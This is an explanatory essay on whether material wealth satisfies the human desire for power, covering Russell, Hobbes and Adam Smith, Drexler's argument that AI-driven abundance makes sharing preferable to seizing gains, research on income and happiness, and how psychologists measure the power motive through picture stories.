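# The desire for power and control, and whether material wealth satisfies it

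## What does it mean to want power, and how does that differ from wanting wealth or status?

The desire for power is the wish to determine or influence what happens to other people. Philosophers have debated the nature of power since at least Plato, and psychologists and economists have more recently tried to measure how much people want it. An old question is whether people want power only for what it brings them, such as money and safety, or also for its own sake. If people fight for power mainly because it brings wealth, enough wealth for everyone should reduce the fighting. The abundance argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on that hope. It holds that if AI made the world vastly richer, a fair share would be nearly as good as a dominant one, so rivals would gain little by fighting.

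People who already have all they can consume still fight. In *The Impulse to Power*, the opening chapter of his book *Power* (1938), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of Xerxes, the Persian king, who "had no lack of food or raiment or wives" when he set out against Athens. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), Russell told a similar story about the Prussian general Blücher, who saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and thought him a fool for going after Moscow when he already had all this. Neither story shows what Xerxes or Napoleon wanted. They may have wanted glory, or safety from their neighbours, and a person can want either without wanting to command others.

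### Power, autonomy, status and wealth

No discipline has settled on a definition of power, as the psychologist Jennifer Overbeck found in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* (2010). Russell's definition, "the production of intended effects", is among the broadest. By that definition, anyone who wants anything also wants power, because they want to be able to get it. Russell accepted this, and wrote in *The Ethics of Power*, a later chapter of the same book, that if you love your neighbour you will wish for the power to make him happy. The sociologist Max Weber defined power more narrowly, as the chance of carrying out one's will within a social relationship even when others resist. Overbeck describes a long tradition of separating "power to" act from "power over" people. A hermit who can build a house has power to act but no power over anyone. Power over people is the sense that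 matters here, because it is what people quarrel about when they quarrel over who decides.

Autonomy is control over one's own outcomes, free from the decisions of others. Interference occurs when somebody else decides what happens to you, and interference aversion is the dislike of it. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular choice that binds oneself or others. *Decision Rights*, by the economists Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), defines freedom, power and interference precisely, in terms of what would change if a person's preferences changed. If you had wanted something different and your own outcome would have changed as a result, you have freedom; if another person's outcome would have changed, you have power. You suffer interference if your outcome would have been different had somebody else wanted something different.

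Neri and Rommeswinkel's test depends on people's preferences, so performing an act isn't enough to give someone power over the people it affects. A clerk who stamps every form in a pile affects hundreds of people, but has no power over any of them if the rules leave no choice about stamping. They illustrate the scheme with a firm of two people and two decisions, each of which affects both people. If one person makes both decisions, that person has freedom and power and suffers no interference, while the other has only interference. If each makes one decision, both have some freedom, some power and some interference. Autonomy in the everyday sense includes both freedom and the absence of interference. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, likewise divide it into influence over one's own outcomes and non-interference from others.

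Status is respect and voluntary deference from other people. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, a review of research on rank in organisations, stress that status exists only in the eyes of others, whereas power belongs to the person who holds it. They define power as unequal control over resources that somebody values, and treat influence as a possible result. Economists who run experiments on power mostly count the influence itself as the power. Under Magee and Galinsky's definition, power depends on what other people want. A manager who chooses the staff for a prestigious project has power only over employees who would like to be on it.

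Suppose an engineer holds several posts at the same firm. As duty manager, she decides who works at weekends, but head office sets her own hours, her colleagues think little of her and the pay is poor. She has power without autonomy, status or wealth. Some years later she is an expert everyone admires and consults, but her pay is the same, she has no staff or budget, and a superior sets her every task. She now has only status. She then moves to a neglected research project where she can work as she likes, badly paid and unnoticed, which gives her only autonomy. Finally, she inherits a fortune while serving out her notice in a junior post, where a supervisor still tells her what to do. For those last weeks she has wealth without autonomy. Once she leaves, she can use her money to avoid other people's control, which is one reason power, autonomy, status and wealth so often occur together.

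Power and status can also turn into one another. Magee and Galinsky give the example of an employee who gains power when her reputation for competence earns her control of a budget. But power does not reliably bring respect. Observers tend to judge powerful people of low status harshly because their position looks undeserved.

Power does not reliably bring autonomy either. *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, by Leach, Weick and Lammers, combined experiments in which people recalled an event and rated how much control they had had over others and over themselves. People who recalled having control over others did not feel clearly more autonomous than people who recalled having none. The standardised difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.77, so the studies could have missed a fairly large effect. In a separate survey of 266 students, those who felt more able to influence others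 also felt somewhat more in control of their own lives (a correlation of 0.21), but the link was weaker among those who scored high on either scale. Memories of ordinary life are weak evidence about presidents or company founders. Still, the pattern will be familiar to many managers, whose responsibility for other people takes up much of their time.

### Why the wish for goods weakens

Wealth is the stock of goods, and of claims on goods, that a person owns. People want much of it in order to consume, and wants of that kind can be satiated. They weaken as a person gets more of the thing, until more adds little or nothing. Economists have a related principle, diminishing marginal utility, that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. A first winter coat keeps its owner from freezing, a second is useful while the first is being cleaned, and a tenth adds very little.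 The principle does not guarantee that a want ever ends, because the value of one more unit can keep shrinking without reaching zero, so a person may care very little about having more and still prefer it.

Russell thought that the desire to consume has a limit. A boa constrictor that has eaten sleeps until it is hungry again, and the human desire for commodities, once separated from power and glory, "can be fully satisfied by a moderate competence", meaning a modest but sufficient income. He thought rich people make really expensive purchases for other reasons, such as buying a private gallery of Old Masters for glory or a corrupt legislature for power.

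By 1950 Russell had changed his emphasis. His Nobel lecture lists acquisitiveness, the wish to own as much as possible, with rivalry, vanity and the love of power among the desires that nobody can fully satisfy. Russell had once taken in two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine. They had plenty to eat in his house, but they spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. His two statements are consistent if one separates consuming from owning. The girls were no longer hungry, but they were guarding against future hunger. A person can therefore have enough to consume and still want more wealth, so a billionaire's continued accumulation does not by itself show a love of power.

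Power also differs from goods in how widely it can be held. A factory can make enough coats for everybody, but two people cannot each have the final say over the same decision. As Overbeck notes, power over people is a relation, and one person cannot have it unless others are subordinate. Two people can share a decision by taking turns or requiring each other's consent, but each then has less control over it than someone who decides alone.

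### Power as a means and as an end

A thing has instrumental value to someone if it helps them get something else, and intrinsic value if they would want it even if it got them nothing else. Russell applied this distinction to power in *The Ethics of Power*, writing that the person who desires power as a means "has first some other desire" and wants power in order to fulfil it. In *Who wants Power?*, the economists Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) quote the political example that he gave next. One man enters public life because he wants to see certain measures enacted, while another wants only personal success and adopts whatever programme seems likely to bring it.

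The distinction is hard to apply in practice, even to Russell's own favourite example. He considered Baron Holstein, who by his account controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906, a nearly pure lover of power. Holstein lived in a slum, avoided the emperor and refused invitations to court. He was skilled at blackmail but didn't use it to gain money or fame. This is good evidence that someone can want power without wanting wealth or status. But Russell adds that Holstein used blackmail to force through the foreign policy he preferred, which looks like power as a means by the test of *The Ethics of Power*.

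In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which stops only at death. This is the most famous statement that the pursuit of power never ends, and it treats power largely as a means. Hobbes says people can seek more power even when they don't hope for greater delight and could be content with moderate power, because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have "without the acquisition of more". A farmer with good land and a stronger neighbour, for example, may need a wall, then allies, then a say in what the allies do, just to keep farming.

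Kings are in the same position on a larger scale, which is why, in Hobbes's view, even the most powerful people try to secure their power with laws at home and wars abroad. Once they are secure, he wrote, a new desire follows. Some kings want ease and sensual pleasure, others want admiration for their skill in some art, and others want fame from new conquests, so they continue to wage war even though they are safe.

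Adam Smith described something closer to a taste for command itself, a pleasure in giving an order where one would otherwise have to bargain. He believed that the work of free labourers is cheaper in the end than the work of slaves, so he had to explain why slavery lasted. The philosopher Aaron Garrett (2025) sets out the several parts of Smith's answer in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*. A central one is the "love of domination and authority", which Smith feared was natural to mankind. Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer", and that nothing mortifies him so much as having to persuade his inferiors.

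Smith's own facts make it unclear whether slaveholders gave up profits for the pleasure of domineering. If they did, slavery would be strong historical evidence that people will give up wealth for power. But Smith acknowledged that West Indian sugar plantations were generally far more profitable than any other cultivation known in Europe or America, and that abolition would have wiped out most of a planter's capital, which consisted of slaves. Garrett concludes that slavery persists where the love of domineering and self-interest reinforce each other, and that only particular individuals would sacrifice prudence to domination. Because planters got rich by giving orders, their behavior tells us little about whether they would have kept the wealth or the power if they had to choose.

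### Three reasons why wealth might fail to satisfy

The claim that wealth does not satisfy the desire for power could be true for several reasons. One is that people want power for itself, and no quantity of other goods replaces it. Another, which comes from Hobbes, is that people want power as protection, and wealth does not protect them well enough. General enrichment may not help with that, because the people they fear get richer too. A third is that having power makes people want more of it. Russell claimed that the experience of power greatly strengthens the love of it, and offered as examples autocrats who become more tyrannical over time and well-to-do ladies before 1914, whose pleasure in ordering their servants about increased with age.

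All of these could be true of the same person, but they point to different remedies. If people seek power for security, a constitution or treaty they trust might give them what money cannot. Guarantees will do much less for someone who enjoys deciding for others, and who will probably settle only for some actual power. If using power makes people want more of it, how much they start with and how long they keep it matter more than what they receive for giving it up.

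To test whether anyone wants power for itself, researchers have to remove the other benefits that power brings. Gomez-Martinez and Herz had participants divide money between two strangers, so the division did not affect the participants' own earnings. They first found two divisions between which a participant was indifferent, then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between them privately rather than let someone else choose. Some participants were willing to pay, even though this gained them no preferred outcome, autonomy or admiration, only the act of deciding for others.

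Testing the security reading requires the opposite manipulation, which would make people safer or freer without changing their power over others, then measure whether they still want more of it. Safety here should include safety from being overruled, because Neri and Rommeswinkel found that a dislike of interference explained most of their participants' bids for a decision right better than a liking for power did. *It's All About Control*, an Association for Psychological Science news release on experiments by Ena Inesi and colleagues, reports that people with an abundance of choice strive less for power. We would expect this if power were partly a substitute for control over one's own life, but it would be hard to explain if people wanted power only for itself.

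Escalation is the hardest to establish, because it requires observing the same people before and after they gain power. Comparing powerful people with everyone else isn't enough, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Russell observed that where positions are open to all, the people who most desire power are the likeliest to get them, so a cabinet would probably be full of people who love power even if holding office changed nobody. Experimenters can avoid this selection problem by assigning power at random, though the power they can assign is small and brief. Average results may also not apply to the people who gain the most power. Russell thought that the love of power varies greatly between people and that love of ease or pleasure often keeps it in check, but also that people in whom it is weak seldom have much effect on events. Even if a study found that most volunteers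 lose interest in power once they are comfortable, the few who compete for the highest posts might behave differently.

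## Does the appetite for consumption run out, and why might that make sharing attractive?

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early writing on nanotechnology, worked out the abundance argument step by step. He presented it in 2018 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and returned to it in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). The word "Paretotopian" comes from economics, where a change is Pareto-preferred if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that a wide range of people today would strongly prefer to the present.

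Drexler expects AI to automate research and development and then most other work, greatly increasing productive capacity. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold expansion takes two centuries, which is too far off for anyone to bargain over. His argument is about leaders who expect that much growth within their planning period and have to decide beforehand whether to share it or fight over it.

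### A fixed pie, a larger one and an enormous one

Drexler begins with two actors, A and B, who divide a fixed stock of one unit, say 0.5 each. Whatever A gains, B loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

He then switches from amounts to utility, the value someone gets from an amount, and assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources. Every doubling then adds the same utility, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If A's share rises from a half to 90%, A's holding grows by a factor of 1.8, a utility gain of ln 1.8, or 0.59. B's holding falls to a fifth of what it was, a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. B loses more than A gains, but A still has reason to want the bigger share.

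If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5 units, an even split gives each actor 0.75, a gain of 0.41 in utility. If A kept all the growth and left B at 0.5, A would gain 0.69 and B nothing. If A succeeded in taking 90% of the new total, A would gain 0.99 and B would lose 1.20. Both actors can now gain, but A would still gain more than twice as much by taking 90% as by splitting the total evenly.

With a thousandfold expansion, an even split gives each actor 500 units, and each gains ln 1000, or 6.91. If A takes 90% instead, A gains ln 1800, or 7.50, so settling for half gives A about 92% of the benefit of taking nine tenths. Even with only 10%, B has 100 units, 200 times what B started with. In his talk, Drexler imagined the billionaires staying on top and building starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft".

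He adds that "greed brings risk", because an actor who tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance that a fair offer would not. He argues that even a modest chance of losing makes the attempt a bad bet, since success adds so little.

### Why the cost of failure matters

On the logarithmic curve, raising a share from half to 90% of the total adds 0.59 whether the total is 1, 1.5 or 1,000, so the curve alone doesn't make the bigger share less valuable as the total grows. The 0.59 looks small in the last case only in comparison with the 6.91 gained when the total rises from 1 to 1,000.

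Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote. He compares a choice between spending $100,000 and $200,000 a year with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value, yet he believes most people would be far more motivated by the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on a person's position when they evaluate it. He therefore insists that the actors must make one decision about the whole expansion in advance, rather than a series of small ones. He offers no evidence for the psychological claim, though it is plausible. It also suggests that agreements could come under strain later, because someone used to 500 units may see 900 much as people now see a large pay rise.

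Suppose A can either take an even split for certain or try to seize 90%, with probability *p* of success. If the attempt fails, A loses the entire expansion and returns to 0.5. The attempt is then worthwhile only if 7.50 × *p* is more than 6.91, which requires a chance of success above 92%. With a 50% expansion, A would have needed only a 41% chance.

But a failed grab might not cost A the whole expansion. If A is left with a tenth of the new total, A still has 100 units and gains 5.30 in utility. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 73%, the same threshold as when the total is fixed. The threshold is the same because a thousandfold expansion multiplies the winning share, the losing share and the even split by the same number, which under logarithmic utility adds the same amount to the utility of each.

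A more steeply diminishing curve gives the same pattern. Utility is bounded if no quantity of resources can raise it above some ceiling. An example is *u* = −1/*c*, where *c* is the amount someone has. A's utility starts at −2 and rises to −0.002 with an even split of the thousandfold total. Since the ceiling is 0, half the total already provides 99.9% of the improvement that any amount of wealth could bring. The table gives the odds of success that A would need, and includes for comparison a linear curve, on which every unit is worth the same.

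| How value rises with resources | Failure returns A to 0.5 | Failure leaves A a tenth of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: *u* = *c* | 56% | 50% |
| Logarithmic: *u* = ln *c* | 92% | 73% |
| Bounded: *u* = −1/*c* | 99.96% | 90% |

The figures in the last column stay the same however much there is to share. Diminishing returns make people cautious about gambling with their share, whether the world is poor or rich. Abundance makes them more cautious only if a failed attempt to seize more would also put growth at risk. It might not, since West Germany and Japan became rich within a generation of losing a world war.

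The result would change if A's wants ended completely instead of only weakening. If A had no use for more than 50 units, then 100, 500 and 900 units would all be worth the same to A, and A would have no reason to seize anything, even if failure carried no penalty.

The sums also assume that an actor who offers to share will receive a share. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B will seize all the growth and leave A at 0.5, the expected gain from offering to share falls from 6.91 to 5.18. Striking first then becomes the better choice at a 69% chance of success, instead of 92%. A would be grabbing out of fear of B, which is Hobbes's problem again. Drexler replies that defences can be made strong enough that one actor's resources need not threaten another's, even if the division is unequal. He presents this as a conclusion and says that the subject needs further investigation.

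His essay lists other reasons to expect less conflict. Some desires can be fully satisfied, and many people can use the same information without using it up. He grants that people also care about their relative position, but thinks a vast increase in absolute wealth would make this less of a problem, since the rich could keep their lead while everyone lived very well. He makes one exception, writing that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". His model includes only resources, so it leaves out any value people place on control for its own sake.

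### Does happiness stop rising with income?

If the appetite for consumption has a limit, happiness should stop rising with income at some point. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), the best-known study to find such a point, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. It separated two meanings of "happiness", life evaluation and emotional wellbeing. For life evaluation, respondents placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. For emotional wellbeing, they said yes or no to having felt enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress and other emotions the day before.

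Life evaluation rose across the whole range of incomes. People in households with more than $120,000 a year scored 0.23 higher on the ladder than those with $90,000 to $120,000, who scored 0.23 higher than those with $60,000 to $90,000. Emotional wellbeing also rose with income, but the top two groups did not differ reliably in good feelings, sadness and worry, or stress. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional wellbeing stopped improving at about $75,000, the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 group.

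*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. The study used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average happiness rose almost linearly with the logarithm of household income, with practically the same slope above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109).

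Killingsworth thought the earlier plateau could have come from the yes-or-no questions, because a person who already answers yes to every question about good feelings can't report any further improvement. His own scale left more room, and only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

If wellbeing rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, each extra dollar adds less, but there is no visible ceiling. Killingsworth's example is that households on $20,000 and $60,000 should differ in wellbeing by the same amount as households on $60,000 and $180,000. The first increase takes an extra $40,000, the second takes $120,000, and a third would take $360,000. When researchers plot wellbeing against dollars instead, the line bends so sharply that it can seem to go flat, and Kahneman and Deaton themselves warned against reading a limit into such graphs.

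The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the phone data, looking separately at happier and unhappier people at each level of income. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose quickly up to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. In the middle of the distribution, it kept rising at about the same rate. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

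They compared the Gallup questions to a memory test so easy that only people with dementia fail it. The test measures the severity of dementia but cannot distinguish between healthy people. Similarly, the Gallup questions measured unhappiness, so Kahneman and Deaton had found that unhappiness stops falling above a certain income. The three suggested that money does little to relieve the troubles that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

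Even this limited plateau is uncertain. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) pointed out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. Their method also allowed happiness among the least happy to jump at the threshold, which makes little sense. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If there was any flattening, it came only after $200,000, where participants were few.

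The effect of income is also small. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Kahneman and Deaton estimated that a fourfold difference in income affected a day's emotions less than a third as much as a headache did.

With these figures, we can roughly translate Drexler's argument into points of happiness. A five-point rise over that range of incomes is a little under two points per unit of logarithmic utility. If the trend continued, a thousandfold rise in income would add about 12 points, and going from a half share to 90% would add one more. That one point is the expected difference in happiness between people on $50,000 and people on $90,000, which is too small to start a war over if the goal is happiness.

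The translation is only a rough guide, because it extends the line far beyond the data. Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's participants had household incomes above $500,000, and a thousandfold rise would take his median household from $85,000 to $85 million a year. All these studies also compare richer and poorer people living at the same time. Some of the benefit of a high income may come from having more than one's neighbours, which a successful grab for nine tenths could provide but growth that makes everybody richer could not.

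Income also buys things other than consumption. Killingsworth asked participants how much they felt in control of their lives, and their answers statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. Money may make people happier by giving them control, but this result does not prove it, because people who feel happy may also feel more in control. If money does have this effect, much of what people value in a high income is autonomy, and they may keep wanting more money after they have bought everything they care to consume.

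### The very rich

General surveys include few rich people, so researchers have studied them separately. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used two commercial surveys covering more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In the first, people worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied with their lives than people worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those worth $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, but the evidence for those above $15 million was weaker. In the second survey, only people with at least $10 million were happier than those with $1 million to $1.9 million. The differences were small. In the first survey, average satisfaction ranged from 5.79 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale.

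The second survey also asked people who had not rated their happiness at 10 out of 10 how much more wealth would raise it by one point. The most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would. This could mean that they had enough, or that they lacked something other than money. Most of the others named an amount, often 50% more or double. When asked what would bring them to a 10, the largest group, 27%, said ten times their current wealth. The pattern of answers was the same at every level of wealth, so someone with $10 million was about as likely as someone with $1 million to think that doubling it would help. This is roughly what logarithmic utility predicts.

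More recently, Killingsworth compared the ordinary earners he had studied with two wealthy groups from earlier studies, millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, published by his business school, average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) gives a score of 4.6 for people earning about $100,000. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

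A logarithmic curve would produce that ratio. Going from $25,000 a year to $75,000 triples an income, and tripling it three more times leads to about $2 million, which is not unusual for the very rich. But satisfaction varied less among the millionaires studied by Donnelly and colleagues than a simple logarithmic curve would predict. Among Killingsworth's ordinary earners, a four- or fivefold difference in income went with about half a point of life satisfaction, while at least a fivefold difference in wealth among the millionaires went with less than a fifth of a point. The comparison is loose, since one study measured income and the other wealth, but it suggests that the curve is flatter at the top.

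It is also hard to say how much of the difference money causes, because happier people may earn more. Knowledge at Wharton notes that Killingsworth's study does not prove causation. Lotteries provide better evidence because chance picks the winners, but few prizes are very large. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who won about $200,000 on average. The winners were under more mental stress in the year they won and had slightly better psychological wellbeing two years later.

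### How quickly extra money loses its value

Economists measure the rate of decline with the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 gives logarithmic utility, where doubling someone's income halves the value of the next dollar. An elasticity of 2 gives the curve −1/*c*, where doubling income cuts that value to a quarter.

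*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimates the elasticity from six happiness surveys, which together cover more than 50 countries from 1972 to 2005. The estimates all fall between 1.19 and 1.34. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, uses the same quantity to decide how much weight to give benefits that will go to richer people in the future. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible values and adopts 1.0.

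The difference between an elasticity of 1.0 and one of 1.3 is slight at ordinary incomes but matters more over a thousandfold expansion, because any constant elasticity above 1 implies that utility has a ceiling. At 1.3, an even split of the expansion takes each actor 87% of the way from their starting utility to that ceiling. Trying to take 90% of the expansion is then worthwhile for A only if the chance of success is at least 98% when failure leaves A with none of it, or 79% when failure leaves A with a tenth. These figures assume that the elasticity stays constant, which surveys can't test at incomes nobody has had yet.

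In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (2026), the economist James Hammitt doubts that anyone can objectively measure how the value of extra money declines as people get richer. Happiness surveys can measure it only if each point on the scale stands for the same amount of wellbeing. A person who moves from 7 to 8 must gain as much as one who moves from 4 to 5, and nobody can check this. Many economists infer the rate of decline from how people behave when they face risks. Hammitt regards this as a logical mistake, because someone who dislikes risk might refuse a gamble even if extra money would add as much to their wellbeing as the money they already have.

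This objection affects the two halves of the abundance argument differently. The odds in the table depend on how willing A is to gamble, which happiness surveys do not measure. The surveys would predict A's choice only if A gambled to maximize their own average happiness. A founder or general who enjoys risk might take the gamble at much worse odds than 92%, even if another billion would not make them any happier.

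### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022) took a more direct approach in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asking 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make someone the richest person in the world. Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion, Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, according to a University of Exeter news release.

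An equal share of a thousandfold expansion would give a typical American household far more than $10 million, so by their own estimate most people would have as much as they wanted. They might be wrong, because people who have never had $10 million may not know what they would want once they did. Most of the millionaires in the survey by Donnelly and colleagues still named a further sum that would make them happier. Economists who responded to Bain and Bongiorno made a related objection that wants are insatiable, citing Richard Easterlin's work on American survey data from 1975 to 1991.

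The minority still matters, because the few who compete for the highest posts may not share most people's moderate wants. People who chose the largest sum tended to be young city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence highly, according to a summary in The Optimist Daily (2022). They may want money without limit because they see it as a way to power, or they may want a great deal of everything. Killingsworth also found that happiness rose with income more than four times as steeply among people who considered money important as among those who did not.

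## How do psychologists measure the power motive, and what does it predict?

The power motive, or *n* Power (short for "need for power"), is a lasting disposition to find it rewarding to have an impact on other people. Since the 1950s, psychologists have often tried to measure it by having people invent stories and counting how often the characters try to affect one another. They use stories rather than asking people directly, as Bain and Bongiorno did about money, because they doubt that people know what drives them. The American psychologists David McClelland and John Atkinson developed the method to study the wish to achieve, and David Winter later built a widely used scoring system for power.

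### From a picture to a score

*Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) explains the method, which psychologists call the picture story exercise, step by step. Participants look at a picture for 10 to 15 seconds. Once it is out of sight, they spend about five minutes writing an imaginative story about who the people are, what led up to the scene, what they want and how it will end. They usually do this for four to eight pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger, two women in a laboratory or a pair of trapeze artists in mid-air.

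The pictures have to be ambiguous. Nearly everyone who sees one boxer punching another writes about a fight, so that picture does little to distinguish between people. If the picture shows a boxer staring into space, one person might write about a knockout and another about the boxer's evening with his sweetheart. Experimenters avoid the word "test" and keep any stopwatch hidden, because social pressure can distort the stories.

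Scorers then look for power imagery. Winter's rules, as Schultheiss (2007) lists them in *A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation*, cover characters who act forcefully, give help or advice that nobody requested, or try to control other people. They also cover characters who persuade, bribe or argue, who try to impress others, who stir up strong emotions in others without sharing them, or who worry about their reputation. Suppose a participant writes this about the captain and the passenger:

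> The captain is off duty. A passenger mentions that his son wants to go to sea. Without being asked, the captain explains at length which shipping lines the boy should avoid. The two men like each other and agree to dine together. At dinner the captain describes a storm, hoping to impress the whole table. The food is good. When the passenger wanders onto the bridge, the captain orders him off.

A scorer would find three power images: the unrequested advice, the attempt to impress the table and the order to leave the bridge. The plan to dine together counts towards the affiliation motive, the wish for friendly relationships. The captain's rank doesn't count, because holding a powerful position is different from wanting to affect people. Longer stories tend to contain more images, so researchers often convert the count to a rate. Three images in 75 words is 40 per thousand. Schultheiss and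 Pang expect about seven images in total from stories about four pictures that strongly suggest power, so three in a single story is a lot.

The example also shows how broad the definition is. The captain's fatherly advice counts as much as his order, and *Power motivation revisited* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of these scoring systems, groups inspiration and nurturance with coercion and aggression. The captain's wish to impress the others at the table is closer to wanting status than wanting power. So a keen teacher or a show-off could score high without wanting authority over anybody.

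### How researchers decided what counts as power imagery

To decide which themes indicate the power motive, researchers compared stories by people whose power motive was probably active with stories by people in a neutral state, and kept the themes that distinguished the two. In 1957 Joseph Veroff compared candidates in student elections with students who weren't running. James Uleman later compared students playing the role of a powerful experimenter with students playing the role of participant. Winter played charismatic speeches to one group and neutral travel reports to another, then combined his categories with Veroff's and Uleman's.

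Scores from Veroff's original system predicted assertive behaviour in some conditions but not in others. According to Schultheiss and Pang, psychologists concluded that he had measured a fear of weakness, and that his high scorers wanted to control the means of influence so that other people could not use influence against them. Hobbes gave the same reason for seeking power. Winter revised the system to identify people who find influence attractive in itself.

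Later experiments confirmed that power scores change with the situation. In *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* (2018), Denzinger and Brandstätter review studies in which the scores rose after people watched part of *The Godfather Part II*, and after they gave a talk to a panel of stony-faced judges. The talk did not raise scores for achievement or affiliation. These results are good evidence that the stories reflect something related to power. But the experiments tested a temporary state, and researchers need a further assumption to conclude that someone who writes many power images on an ordinary day has a strong and lasting motive.

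### How reliable are the scores?

Trained scorers agree well. Schultheiss and Pang recommend at least 12 hours of practice, and scorers must reach 85% agreement with an expert before they start on real stories. An experienced scorer needs 16 to 40 hours to score six stories each from 80 people. Some researchers now automate the scoring. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), for example, used language models trained on stories that experts had scored.

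The scores are less stable over time. Schultheiss and Pang combined studies that had tested people twice, and estimated an average correlation of 0.71 between scores a day apart, 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month, 0.37 after a year and 0.25 after ten years. At a correlation of 0.25, people's scores at age 30 account for only about 6% of the variation in their scores at 40. Schultheiss and Pang call this moderate stability and say that questionnaire measures of personality decline at a similar rate. The scores are still a weak basis for predicting what a particular young official will want a decade later.

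Critics have objected most to the exercise's low internal consistency, which means that its parts agree poorly with one another. Someone who fills one story with power imagery often leaves it out of the next, and the consistency coefficient is usually only 0.20 to 0.50. For most psychological tests, a coefficient that low would suggest that the score is largely noise.

Atkinson replied that motives should be expected to fluctuate. Writing about power partly satisfies the motive, he argued, so it recedes for a while and then returns, sooner in people who have more of it. Schultheiss and Pang cite a study by David Reuman in which scores that varied more from story to story predicted behaviour better, as Atkinson's theory implied. But in a later review, *Implicit motives* (2021), Schultheiss and Köllner describe the evidence for this fluctuation as inconsistent. They prefer a different defence,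 that people want power in some situations and not in others. One person may write about power whenever a picture shows a couple, and another only when it shows a contest. In support, they cite studies in which people's patterns across the pictures stayed moderately stable over two weeks and over 18 months.

### Why one success does not end the motive

Winter and McClelland thought of a motive as a recurring goal, unlike an ambition such as becoming mayor, which ends once the person is elected. Schultheiss and Köllner describe a motive as a capacity for a certain kind of pleasure. People with a strong power motive enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others, and dislike others having such an impact on them. People with a weak power motive get little pleasure from affecting others in these ways.

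The pleasure then teaches people to seek similar occasions. A student who enjoys winning over a hostile audience, for example, notices the next chance to speak and puts effort into taking it. Two experimental studies by the psychologist Peter Stoeckart and colleagues offer some support for this. Participants could press either of two keys, one followed by dominant faces and the other by submissive ones. The higher their power scores, the more they favoured the key followed by submissive faces.

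However, a want can return without being insatiable. Russell's boa constrictor gets hungry again, but it is content after each meal. If the power motive works the same way, a person might be satisfied with a steady supply of influence, without needing a growing one. That influence would not have to come from giving commands, since teaching and advising also affect people. Money would help only if it bought opportunities to have influence.

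The definition also combines the wish for power to affect others with the wish to be free from their interference, two wishes that the economists' experiments try to separate. Psychologists cannot tell from a person's story score which wish is stronger.

### Stories and questionnaires give different answers

People's answers when asked whether they want power are almost unrelated to their story scores, although asking would be much easier. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 participants. For power, the average correlation between story scores and self-descriptions was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.13. It was 0.14 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation.

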